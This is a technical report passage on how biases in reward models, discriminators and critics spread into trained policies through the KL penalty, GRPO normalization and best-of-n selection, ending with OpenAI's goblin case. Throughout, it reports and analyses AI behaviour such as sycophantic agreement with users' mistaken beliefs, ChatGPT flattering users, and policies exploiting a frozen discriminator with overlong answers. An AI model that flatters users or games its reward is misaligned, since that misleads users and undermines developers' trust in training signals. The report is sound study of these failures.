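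Now suppose that responses with and without "Okay" score alike, except that "Okay" earns a bonus d. Z cancels when one probability is divided by another, which leaves

new odds = old odds × exp( d/β )

If 1 percent of the starting model's responses open with "Okay", the odds are 1 to 99. A bonus of 0.1 then has these effects:

| β | Odds multiplied by | New frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
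| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

In the Bradley-Terry model, a small bonus of 0.1 corresponds to labellers choosing the response with "Okay" 52.5 percent of the time when nothing else differs. Training multiplies the starting odds by the labellers' odds of 52.5 to 47.5 at β = 1, and by the fiftieth power of those odds at β = 0.02. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the limit with no penalty: if 51 percent of labellers prefer one of two answers and the reward model reflects this accurately, the policy with the highest average score always gives that answer.

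The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. Throughout this report, a larger β means a stronger penalty, but some papers, including Christian and colleagues' work on Gemma and Llama, write β for the inverse quantity, so the exponent becomes β × r and a larger β means a weaker penalty.

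Real training only approximates this optimum. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies a simplified policy that chooses among a few kinds of response, and finds that the KL penalty pulls the log odds back towards their starting value in proportion to how far they have moved. If the bonus pushes the log odds forward at a steady rate d, the bonus and the penalty balance at a distance of d/β, which is the formula above. Without a penalty, there is no balance point. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in this case and under idealized conditions, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a steady rate, so a small difference in score compounds for as long as training continues.

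### Which traits grow

In practice, responses that open with "Okay" differ from the others in more than one word. A more general rule comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, who analysed why chatbots often agree more with users' mistaken beliefs after training on human feedback. When optimization pressure is weak,

change in a trait's frequency ≈ covariance(trait, score) / β

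where the covariance is taken over the policy's own responses to a prompt. If a share p of the responses has the trait, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap between the average score with the trait and the average score without it.

In the "Okay" example at β = 1, the rule gives an increase of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about a tenth of a percentage point, matching the table. At β = 0.05 it predicts a new frequency of 3 percent, but the exact answer is 7 percent, because the pressure is no longer weak. The rule still works for each small step if one recalculates the covariance from the policy's current responses. Since p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, a trait spreads slowly while it is rare, then quickly, then slowly again once most responses have it.

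A covariance is not a cause. If replies that open with "Okay" also tend to be warmer, and the reward model scores warmth highly, "Okay" will spread even if the reward model is indifferent to the word. The results of Baldo and colleagues fit either explanation. They also found a pattern in text that the reward model never scored. Their story-writing policy reasons in writing before it answers, and the share of these reasoning passages that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 percent. (A covariance of this kind is also how Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, analyse traits with no visible trace in the scored text.)

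Conversely, a reward model may favour bold text in matched pairs, where everything else is equal, while the policy's responses with bold text are usually worse in other ways. The covariance between bold text and score could then be zero or negative, and bold text would not spread. Predicting what a policy will pick up therefore requires scoring that policy's own responses.

Under strong pressure, average scores no longer determine whether training makes a trait more common. The trait spreads if the average of exp(r/β) is higher for responses with it than for those without it, and a few very high scores can dominate that average. Suppose every response without the trait scores 0. Of those with it, 99 percent score −0.1 and 1 percent score 1, so the trait lowers the average score. At β = 1, training makes the trait slightly rarer. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the trait's odds by about 220. A trait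 that makes little difference to the average score, or even lowers it, can therefore become much more common when developers loosen the penalty.

Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the model's first reply. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Because the researchers told the model to write both kinds of response, these gaps in score may differ from those between responses that a policy would write without such instructions.

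### Selecting the best of several responses

A reward model can change behaviour even when the policy isn't trained. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If 1 percent of responses have a certain feature and the reward model always scores them above the rest, the selected response has the feature whenever at least one of the n does. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 15 percent for n = 16 and 47 percent for n = 64.

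"Always wins" is a strong assumption for a small bonus. If the scores also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 0.1 raises the frequency from 1 percent to only about 1.2 percent at n = 16. A theorem by Shapira and colleagues covers both cases:

change in frequency = n × covariance( trait, Uⁿ⁻¹ )

Here U is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. With n = 16, a response at the median gets a weight of 0.5¹⁵, or 0.00003, and one at the 95th percentile gets 0.46, so only traits that are common among the top few responses gain much.

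They used best-of-n selection to test whether the gap in scores predicts the direction of change. They divided the questions by whether the reward model scored agreement or correction higher, based on another model's responses. As n grew, the selected responses agreed with users' mistakes more often on the first group of questions and less often on the second. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect in a trained policy, but not for its size. The second group was also larger, so a reward model that scores agreement higher on a third of questions may not make a chatbot more agreeable overall. However, when they compared two related models, the one trained with PPO agreed with mistakes more often than the one trained without it.

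Selection turns into a habit if developers then fine-tune the policy on the winning responses. If responses with a certain feature always win, one round of best-of-16 raises the feature's frequency from 1 percent to 15 percent among the selected responses. If the fine-tuned policy reproduces that 15 percent, a second round raises it to about 92 percent.

### How GRPO can enlarge a tiny bonus

GRPO, the algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, converts each score into an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the response:

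advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one response in a group of eight opens with "Okay" and scores d higher than the other seven, which tie. The group mean is then d/8 above the score of the seven, so the "Okay" response is 7d/8 above the mean. The standard deviation is √7 × d/8, by the formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). Dividing 7d/8 by the standard deviation gives √7, or about 2.6. Because d cancels out, a difference of 0.1 has the same effect as a difference of 0.0001.

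The advantage shrinks as the feature becomes more common. When a share p of the group has the feature, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p), an expression that also appears in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026). It falls to 1 when four of the eight responses have the feature and to 0.38 when seven do. The policy learns nothing about the feature from a group in which all or none of the responses have it. If only 1 percent of responses have the feature, 92 percent of groups of eight contain none of them, which makes learning considerably slower at first.

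Reward models rarely give exact ties. If the other scores vary with a standard deviation s much larger than d, the divisor is close to s and the feature's average advantage is only about d/s. With d = 0.1 and s = 1 that is 0.1, while chance moves the advantage of any one response by about 1 in either direction. A single group therefore gives almost no information about the feature, but over a run the chance variation averages out and the bonus remains. The runs by Baldo and colleagues used 512 responses per step, or about 100,000 in all. A feature in 1 percent of them would occur about 1,000 times, enough to reduce the random error in its average advantage to about 0.03.

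The enlargement is therefore most serious where a reward model hardly distinguishes between responses. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that when image generators were trained, reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores, and the division turned negligible gaps into large advantages. One reward model pushed the images towards oversaturated colours and another towards an unnaturally dark style, while the scores kept rising. *Pref-GRPO* replaces the scores with the share of pairwise comparisons that each image wins, which substantially reduced the problem. A consistent preference in the model that makes the comparisons would remain, since an image that wins narrowly every time still gets the highest win rate.

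*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from recommendation systems, where a list is rewarded according to how many of up to 40 responders named an item on it. If only one list in a group contains a named item, a single responder's vote gives it the same advantage as votes from all 40. In one run, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally once the experimenters controlled for length, and the paper treats the effect as a worst case.

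The division also affects the KL penalty. Dividing the scores by a standard deviation of 0.1 multiplies them by ten, which is like making β ten times smaller, by the equivalence that Lamparth and colleagues describe. The penalty is therefore relatively weakest on the prompts where the scores differ least. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), many implementations of GRPO divide by the standard deviation by default.

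Some variants of GRPO do not divide by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, so the "Okay" response in the group of eight would have an advantage of 7d/8, or about 0.09 for a bonus of 0.1. Others divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. DAPO, another variant, keeps the group division but discards groups whose scores are all equal. Dropping the division makes the push proportional to the bonus again, but it does not prevent transfer. Baldo and colleagues trained without the division, and "Okay" and "galactic" still transferred.

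### What stops transfer

In the formula for the optimum, a starting probability of zero stays zero at any score, so behaviour that the policy never produces can't spread. Language models seldom give a response a probability of exactly zero, but a kind of response with a probability of one in a million has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing even once in 100,000 samples. The factor p(1 − p) has a weaker form of the same effect, since it is close to zero when the behaviour is rare. Shapira and colleagues note that a policy which is confident of the right answer, whatever the user believes, leaves almost nothing to amplify. If something else in training makes the behaviour more common, the scorer's preference can then amplify it.

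Adding a penalty to the reward can cancel the preference. For a uniform bonus d, the smallest penalty that prevents any increase is d, subtracted from the score of each response with the trait. Shapira and colleagues derive the general version, and warn that it needs a reliable detector of the trait and that the policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Someone also has to identify which trait to penalize, a step that Baldo and colleagues automated. Every five training steps, they used a language model to search 32 recent responses and their scores for undesirable patterns that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge then checked every response for the patterns found so far and subtracted 0.5 points for each. Quality held up better with the penalties, averaging 3.84 on a counselling benchmark late in training, compared with 3.39 without them. But "Okay" spread just as before until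 a penalty covered it explicitly.

Penalizing one trait can also push the model toward another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and penalized long answers. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Correcting the reward model itself can have a similar effect. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at the patterns they had found, but the policy trained on the new reward model developed mostly different patterns.

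A strong KL penalty slows every change, including the improvements that developers want, yet it does little to prevent small habits. Raising a feature's frequency from 1 to 60 percent adds about 2.1 to the KL divergence, however long the responses are. At β = 0.02 the resulting penalty is 0.04 points, less than the 0.06 points that the policy gains on average from the bonus. *ARMOR* (2026) explains the weakness more generally. The penalty is large when the policy produces responses that were unlikely under the starting model, but small when it stops producing some of the likely ones. A policy can therefore narrow down to a few shortcuts with little penalty if the starting model already used them. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) finds that with a weak penalty the optimum tends to concentrate on one kind of response.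 In that case the loss of variety comes from the objective rather than the algorithm, and better optimization would make the loss more complete.

Stopping early works because the log odds take time to move. In the example at β = 0.02, they have to rise by 5 for the feature to reach a frequency of 60 percent. A run that stops halfway, after a rise of 2.5, leaves the feature at 11 percent. Developers need a measure other than the score to decide when to stop, because the score keeps rising. Without penalties, the counselling policy's benchmark result peaked at 3.69, then fell to 3.39. Stopping at the peak limits the damage, but Xiao and colleagues observe that it can't fully remove the bias, because the target that training approaches is itself biased.

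### How a base model's bias can enter twice

The bias Xiao and colleagues describe comes from the starting policy. Because of the KL penalty, the new odds between two responses are the old odds multiplied by a factor that depends on their scores, so any preference in the starting policy remains in the result.

Gemma's preference for "Love" over "Freedom" can therefore affect the result twice, through the starting policy and through the reward model. If a Gemma-based policy starts with odds of 3 to 1 for "Love" and a Gemma-based reward model scores "Love" 0.1 higher, training at β = 0.05 raises the odds to about 22 to 1. With the same reward model and β, a policy that began with no preference would end at about 7.4 to 1, and one that began at 1 to 3, as a Llama-based policy might, would end at about 2.5 to 1. Raising β weakens the reward model's effect but not the starting policy's, so no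 setting of β removes both.

The starting policy can influence the trained model's preferences more than the reward model does. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with two language models, Llama 2 and the smaller OPT, and compared how strongly the starting policy and the reward model favoured one response over the other. The starting policy often gave one response nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect that differences in length explain much of this, since each additional token lowers a response's probability.

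Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the policy's odds match the reward model's. Applying this term to every response made OPT produce highly improbable text, so they limited it to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. On Llama 2, the revised method reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model, measured as a KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57. But the closer match extends to any preference that the reward model acquired by accident.

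## Discriminators and value networks: scorers that learn alongside the model

A reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so a bonus for "Okay" lasts the whole run. Discriminators and value networks keep learning, so they can lose a preference once the policy has adapted to it, and they can develop a new one that no test before training would have found.

### What an ideal discriminator rewards

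Adversarial training sets two models against each other. In *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), one network produces examples and another, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an example came from the real data. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) applied the idea to behaviour, with an expert's actions as the real data and a policy producing the examples. After each change in the policy, the discriminator trains on the new behaviour, and the policy then trains on the discriminator's new scores.

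Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that behaviour x came from the expert. For each x, its training maximizes

p_expert(x) × log D(x) + p_policy(x) × log( 1 − D(x) )

where p_expert(x) and p_policy(x) are the probabilities that the expert and the policy produce x. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the ideal discriminator, a result that *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) also derives:

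D(x) = p_expert(x) / ( p_expert(x) + p_policy(x) )

Suppose the expert opens 30 percent of replies with a question and the policy opens 10 percent that way. If their replies are otherwise indistinguishable, the ideal discriminator gives a reply that opens with a question a score of 0.75. If the policy overshoots to 60 percent, that score falls to 0.33. Once the policy matches the expert in everything, the discriminator gives every reply 0.5, and no behaviour earns more reward than any other.

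A perfect discriminator therefore has no preference of its own. Its scores measure the gap between how often the expert does something and how often the policy does it, and they push the policy towards the expert's frequency whether it does that thing too often or too rarely. The policy still picks up the expert's habits, including bad ones, through ordinary imitation.

Unlike a fixed reward model, a discriminator that trains alongside the policy changes its scores as the policy changes. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a discriminator learns from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, its ideal score is log( p_expert / p_policy ) plus a constant. If the expert uses "Okay" in 1 percent of replies and the policy has drifted to 60 percent, a reply with "Okay" scores 5 points lower than one without. As the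 policy returns to 1 percent, the difference shrinks to zero.

Real discriminators fall short of this ideal because they learn from a limited number of examples and always lag behind the policy. The formula chosen to turn D into a reward can also create a preference, even if D is perfect.

### A survival tendency from the sign of a reward

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied two common reward formulas. For any D between 0 and 1, −log(1 − D) is positive and log D is negative. Since the agent receives zero reward after an episode ends under either formula, each extra step raises its total reward under the first, which encourages it to prolong the episode, and lowers the total under the second, which encourages it to end the episode early.

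The effect is large. Suppose D is 0.5 at every step and the discount is 0.99, so that each step's reward counts 1 percent less than the one before. The totals are:

| Reward | Finish after 10 steps | Never finish |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 6.6 | 69 |
| log D | −6.6 | −69 |

An ideal discriminator outputs exactly 0.5 once the policy has matched the expert. The incentive to stall or quit therefore remains even when imitation has succeeded.

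Kostrikov and colleagues also give an example with three places, a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert walks from the start to the midpoint and then to the goal. The policy goes back from the midpoint to the start once before finishing, so it takes four steps. Steps from the start to the midpoint make up half of each agent's steps, so the ideal D for them is 1/2. Steps to the goal make up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the policy's, so D for them is 2/3. The expert never steps back, so D for that step is 0. Under −log(1 − D), these steps earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. After discounting, the direct route earns 1.78 in total and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more even with a perfect discriminator because the policy collects the reward for the first step twice.

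One experiment tested the reward formula without a trained discriminator. The researchers trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, using an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything. The policy scored about 1,000 points, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and more than a policy that copied the demonstrations directly. Because the discriminator gave everything the same score, it had no preference to pass on, so the policy's tendency to stay upright came from the sign of the reward. "Survival" here only means keeping an episode going, which is very different from a language model saying it wants to avoid shutdown.

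Their fix is to add a marked "finished" state to the end of both the expert's and the policy's episodes. The discriminator scores this state too, and the agent keeps collecting that reward after the episode ends. If D is 0.5 there too, finishing after 10 steps earns 6.6 from the steps and 62.7 from the finished state, for a total of 69.3, the same as never finishing.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With −log(1 − D) and no fix, the arm failed completely, despite 600 human demonstrations. With the fix, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

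Another formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative and equals zero at D = 0.5. But early in training the discriminator easily recognizes the policy's behaviour, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early. Learning a reward for the finished state also addresses this problem.

Most language models receive one score for a complete response, so a longer response doesn't receive more rewards from the scorer. But a penalty on each token can still make the total reward depend on length. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that the KL penalty, applied token by token, lowers the total reward of longer responses and could stop a model from learning to reason at length. The experimenters added a length bonus to compensate.

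### Features unrelated to the task

A discriminator can also learn to favour the wrong things. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms with discriminators that judged camera images, using 100 human demonstrations for each task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red cube while two other blocks lay nearby. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations. It classified 25 new human demonstrations as the policy's work.

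This problem gets worse as the policy improves. While the policy is still bad at the task, the discriminator can recognize it by its poor performance. As the difference in performance shrinks, the discriminator has to rely more on features that have nothing to do with the task.

A discriminator's preference for something the policy can't control mostly wastes the training. The arm had no control over where the blocks started, so it did not acquire a preference for certain block positions, and it failed to learn the task. When the experimenters let the policy's episodes start from the demonstrators' block positions, it did much better.

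If the policy does control the feature, as a language model controls its phrasing, the policy can adopt it. The feature then no longer distinguishes the policy from the expert, so an ideal discriminator would stop rewarding it. The outcome can be worse with a real discriminator. According to *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023), irrelevant features can lead a policy to settle into states that don't amount to meaningful behaviour.

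To fix this, Żołna and colleagues penalize the discriminator when it can tell the expert's first ten frames of an episode from the policy's. Hardly anything has happened by then, so any difference between the two sets of frames is irrelevant to the task. On the task with extra blocks, the best average reward in the first 12 hours rose from about 30 to about 180 with this penalty, out of a possible 200. The comparison method already had another safeguard, which cut the policy's episodes short so that successful behaviour remained a sign of the expert.

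Image generators can pick up a preference from the discriminator's architecture. Besides a score, the generator receives gradients through the discriminator that indicate how to change each pixel. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, found that these gradients can imprint a checkerboard pattern on the images. If the discriminator's first layer processes the image in small windows that move two pixels at a time, some pixels fall into more windows than their neighbours and receive larger gradients. Such a discriminator produced strong checkerboards in a generator with no bias for or against them. The checkerboards were very mild when the windows moved one pixel at a time.

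Most checkerboard patterns, however, come from the way generators enlarge images, and some generators produce them before any training. The gradient path through the discriminator also has no equivalent in language models trained with reinforcement learning, because sampling words breaks the chain of gradients and the policy receives only the score.

### Discriminators as reward models for language models

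Since 2025, several groups have used discriminators to train language models, because a discriminator needs only good example answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called generative adversarial distillation to train small Qwen and Llama models to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat from its text alone. Like a reward model, the discriminator is built from a copy of the small model. It learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the small model's, and GRPO trains the small model on those scores.

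To see whether the discriminator needs to keep learning, they froze one after training it on the small model's early answers. After about 300 steps, the policy was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training with a discriminator that kept learning showed no such collapse over the whole run.

It did not keep the answers at the teacher's length, though. On the main test set, GPT-5-Chat averaged 329 tokens per answer. The largest Qwen model averaged 322 before training and 439 afterwards, and the other four models' answers also ended up longer than both the teacher's and their own before training. An ideal discriminator would have penalised the extra length. This one may have favoured it, or the extra length may have come from how the experimenters chose which saved version of each model to report. They relied partly on ratings from GPT-4o, and language-model judges often favour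 longer answers.

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) asked a Qwen model to write a credible research abstract, without naming a field, and rewarded it when a judge mistook its abstract for a real one. All the real abstracts were biomedical. They first used a fixed judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, whose prompt stated this and showed a real abstract beside each generated one. The reward rose steadily, but the model's output collapsed onto one topic. By the end, 125 of 128 generated abstracts described Pacific oysters exposed to microplastics, which didn't count as biomedical under the experimenters' definition. With a judge that learned alongside the policy, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics stayed varied.

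Besides differing in whether they kept learning, the two judges were different models, and only the learning judge had trained on the real abstracts. The result also doesn't establish that Haiku prefers oysters to other subjects, because the topic may have had a small early advantage that grew as training continued. Comparing Haiku's verdicts on otherwise similar abstracts about different topics would help show whether it has this preference.

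Bou and colleagues also show that a discriminator can learn more than surface features. On a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, a policy trained with a 32-billion-parameter discriminator scored 88 percent, slightly above the 86 percent of a policy trained with a program that checked the answers. With a 1.7-billion-parameter discriminator, the score was 72 percent. Ye and colleagues, however, found no benefit from a discriminator larger than the policy.

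In another task, the policy wrote abstracts for grant proposals from their titles, and a 235-billion-parameter model served as the discriminator. Biomedical researchers could not reliably tell the generated abstracts from real ones, but five other language models picked out the generated one in about 65 percent of pairs, so even a discriminator this large had left differences that other models could detect.

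During that run, the discriminator's accuracy repeatedly fell and recovered. The researchers think that new features of the writing fooled the discriminator for a while and then stopped working, though the policy kept using them. If so, a brief preference in the discriminator can leave a lasting habit in the policy, because nothing pushes the policy to drop a feature that no longer affects the discriminator's score.

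A discriminator's scores also become less informative as the policy improves. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) note that a discriminator judging single answers ends up guessing when the policy matches the expert, and they found that training became unstable. GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation, enlarging the small differences that remain. Cai et al. removed the division and had the discriminator compare the policy's answer with the expert's, allowing it to declare a tie. On a similar number puzzle, their policy reached 54.4 percent accuracy, close to the 57.7 percent of one trained with an answer checker.

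Ma and colleagues stabilized the discriminator by mixing answers from earlier versions of the policy into its training data. Its accuracy on new answers then fell below chance once during the run, compared with six times without the older answers. But the older answers can also bias the discriminator's scores. Suppose the teacher and the current policy both give a certain kind of answer 80 percent of the time, while earlier versions of the policy gave it 50 percent of the time. If half of the discriminator's examples of the policy's work are old, the policy appears to give that kind of answer 65 percent of the time. By their formula, the ideal score then favours that kind of answer by 0.77 points, although the policy already gives it as often as the teacher does. This preference fades as newer answers replace the old ones.

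Another remedy, used in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds the policy's own correct answers to the good examples and deliberately corrupted expert answers to the bad ones. Both groups then contain the expert's style and the policy's, so style is a less reliable way to tell good answers from bad.

### How a useful state comes to look good

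A value network, or critic, predicts future reward, so it gives high values to states that are merely useful for getting reward. Training on its predictions might teach the policy to seek those states for their own sake.

Take a game that pays 1 point for opening a locked door. The policy picks up the key in half of its episodes, and whenever it has the key it opens the door. Ignoring discounting, an accurate critic gives a value of 0.5 before the key and 1 after it. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* uses the standard formula for how much better a step turned out than the critic predicted:

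δ = r + γ V(next state) − V(current state)

where r is the reward for the step, V is the critic's prediction and γ is the discount. Picking up the key gives 0 + 1 − 0.5, or +0.5, and walking past it gives −0.5. Opening the door gives 1 + 0 − 1, which is zero. All the credit goes to the key, which pays nothing, and none goes to the door.

This makes sense because picking up the key is the step that decides the outcome. Two mathematical results limit how far it can distort what the policy learns.

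The simpler result applies when the critic only supplies a baseline, a number b that training subtracts from the total reward the policy actually received. Training adjusts the policy in proportion to that difference, and the baseline's average contribution is

Σ π(a) × ∇log π(a) × b = b × ∇ Σ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, the sum runs over all actions, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the contribution is zero. This holds for any b that doesn't depend on the action, so even a badly wrong critic leaves the expected policy update unchanged, though it can make individual updates noisier.

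The other result concerns reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward has the form

γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(starting state) remains, and the policy can't change that. In the game, an agent can't profit by dropping the key and picking it up again, because dropping it costs whatever picking it up earns. The critic's formula for δ is the true reward plus a term of exactly this form, with V as the potential. Maximizing the discounted sum of δ over whole episodes therefore leads to the same best policy as maximizing the true reward, even if V is wrong.

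*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other kind of extra reward can change the best policy, unless one knows more about the environment. The survival bias is an example, because a constant reward at every step fits the required form if it continues forever, but not if it stops when the episode ends. That is why giving the finished state a reward of its own removes the bias when D is 0.5 everywhere.

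### When value networks escape these guarantees

PPO often uses the critic as more than a baseline. It calculates each action's advantage as a sum of the current and later values of δ, multiplied by γλ for each step into the future, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the critic's predictions for later states cancel and only the baseline remains, but at a lower λ those predictions also affect the advantage. With λ = 0.95 and no discounting (γ = 1), a reward that arrives 100 tokens later has a direct weight of only 0.6 percent, so the critic's predictions largely determine which tokens training reinforces. The expected change in the policy is still correct if those predictions are exact, but if the critic overrates some states, training reinforces the actions that lead to them.

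*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports a case in which such errors changed a language model's behaviour. The experimenters wanted the model to reason at length and rewarded it using a program that checked its final answer. The responses became much shorter, although the program was unlikely to favour short ones. The paper traces the problem to the critic, which had started as a copy of a reward model. Reward models learn to score complete responses, and this one tended to give lower scores at earlier tokens, where the response was less complete. The critic therefore underestimated the value of early states, which inflated the advantages of early tokens, and the model learned to write shorter responses.

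Here a scorer's unintended preference reached the policy, although the reward was sound. To remedy this, the experimenters first trained the critic on responses from a fixed policy until its predictions were accurate, and only then began training the policy. They also trained the critic with λ = 1, so that it learned from the full reward, while using λ = 0.95 for the policy. *VAPO* (2025) does both, but adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the response. The policy still depends on the critic's predictions, but they should be less biased.

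The guarantees also fail when the policy trains directly on the critic's estimates. In TD3, the algorithm that Kostrikov and colleagues used for their robots, the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates, so it can exploit the critic's overestimates. Using V itself as the reward at each step, instead of the change in V, would be worse. In the game with the key, the agent could then get more reward by keeping the key than by opening the door.

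Even when it holds, the shaping theorem describes only the best policy, and a real run may stop well short of it. Two critics with the same ideal outcome can still leave the policy with different habits. Neither result determines how the policy generalizes. If picking up keys always led to reward in training, the policy may keep collecting keys in a game where they open nothing. The same habit could form without a critic, for example in GRPO training on the door's reward alone.

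## Two deployed cases in which a reward signal changed a model

Most of the evidence so far comes from research experiments, but OpenAI has also published accounts of two cases in ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. In one, from 2025, a reward based on users' ratings seems to be part of why the chatbot flattered people. In the other, which OpenAI explained in 2026, a reward for a playful writing style made it talk about goblins.

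### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release, and "gremlin" by 52 percent, though OpenAI doesn't give the baseline rates. The company wasn't especially worried at the time.

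GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise in goblin mentions, and most of them came from one of ChatGPT's personality settings, which was a clue to the cause. Each personality that users can choose has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the conversation. The "Nerdy" prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

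The prompt explains some of this, since a goblin metaphor is a playful use of language. But mentions kept increasing from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. With help from Codex, its coding agent, staff took answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit.

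An unbiased reward would favour the creatures in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce a result at least that high only about 1.3 percent of the time, so the association is probably real. We don't know how strong it was, because the figure counts datasets and doesn't measure the difference in scores.

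The audit also compared whole answers, and those with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. If so, the scorer may have rewarded the playfulness rather than the word itself, though the word would have spread either way. Rescoring the same answers with "goblin" swapped for a duller noun would show whether the word itself raised the score, but OpenAI reports no such test.

OpenAI also does not say what kind of scorer produced the Nerdy reward. If it was a language-model judge given a description of the personality, the preference could have come from the description or from the judge's own training. If it was a reward model, it might have learned the preference from just a few good goblin jokes among the preferred answers.

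### Mentions without the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked mentions both with and without the prompt during training to see whether the habit spread beyond it. Mentions rose by nearly the same factor in both cases. For example, if the rate with the prompt had gone from 1 to 10 percent, the rate without it might have gone from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training.

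This is good evidence but not proof, since another reward that applied in both conditions and also favoured creatures would produce the same parallel rise. OpenAI could rule that out by repeating the run without the Nerdy reward and keeping everything else the same, but it does not report doing this.

The figures from actual use are also hard to reconcile with a parallel rise. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports the values from OpenAI's chart of goblin mentions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881 percent with the Nerdy personality, 737 percent with Quirky, 265 percent with Friendly and 64 percent with the default, and fell with Efficient and Professional. Real conversations differ from training samples, and other training may have reduced the habit in some personalities, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. The ranking fits a habit that spreads most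 easily to contexts similar to the one where it began, but it would also fit if Quirky and Friendly had their own rewards that mildly favoured goblins.

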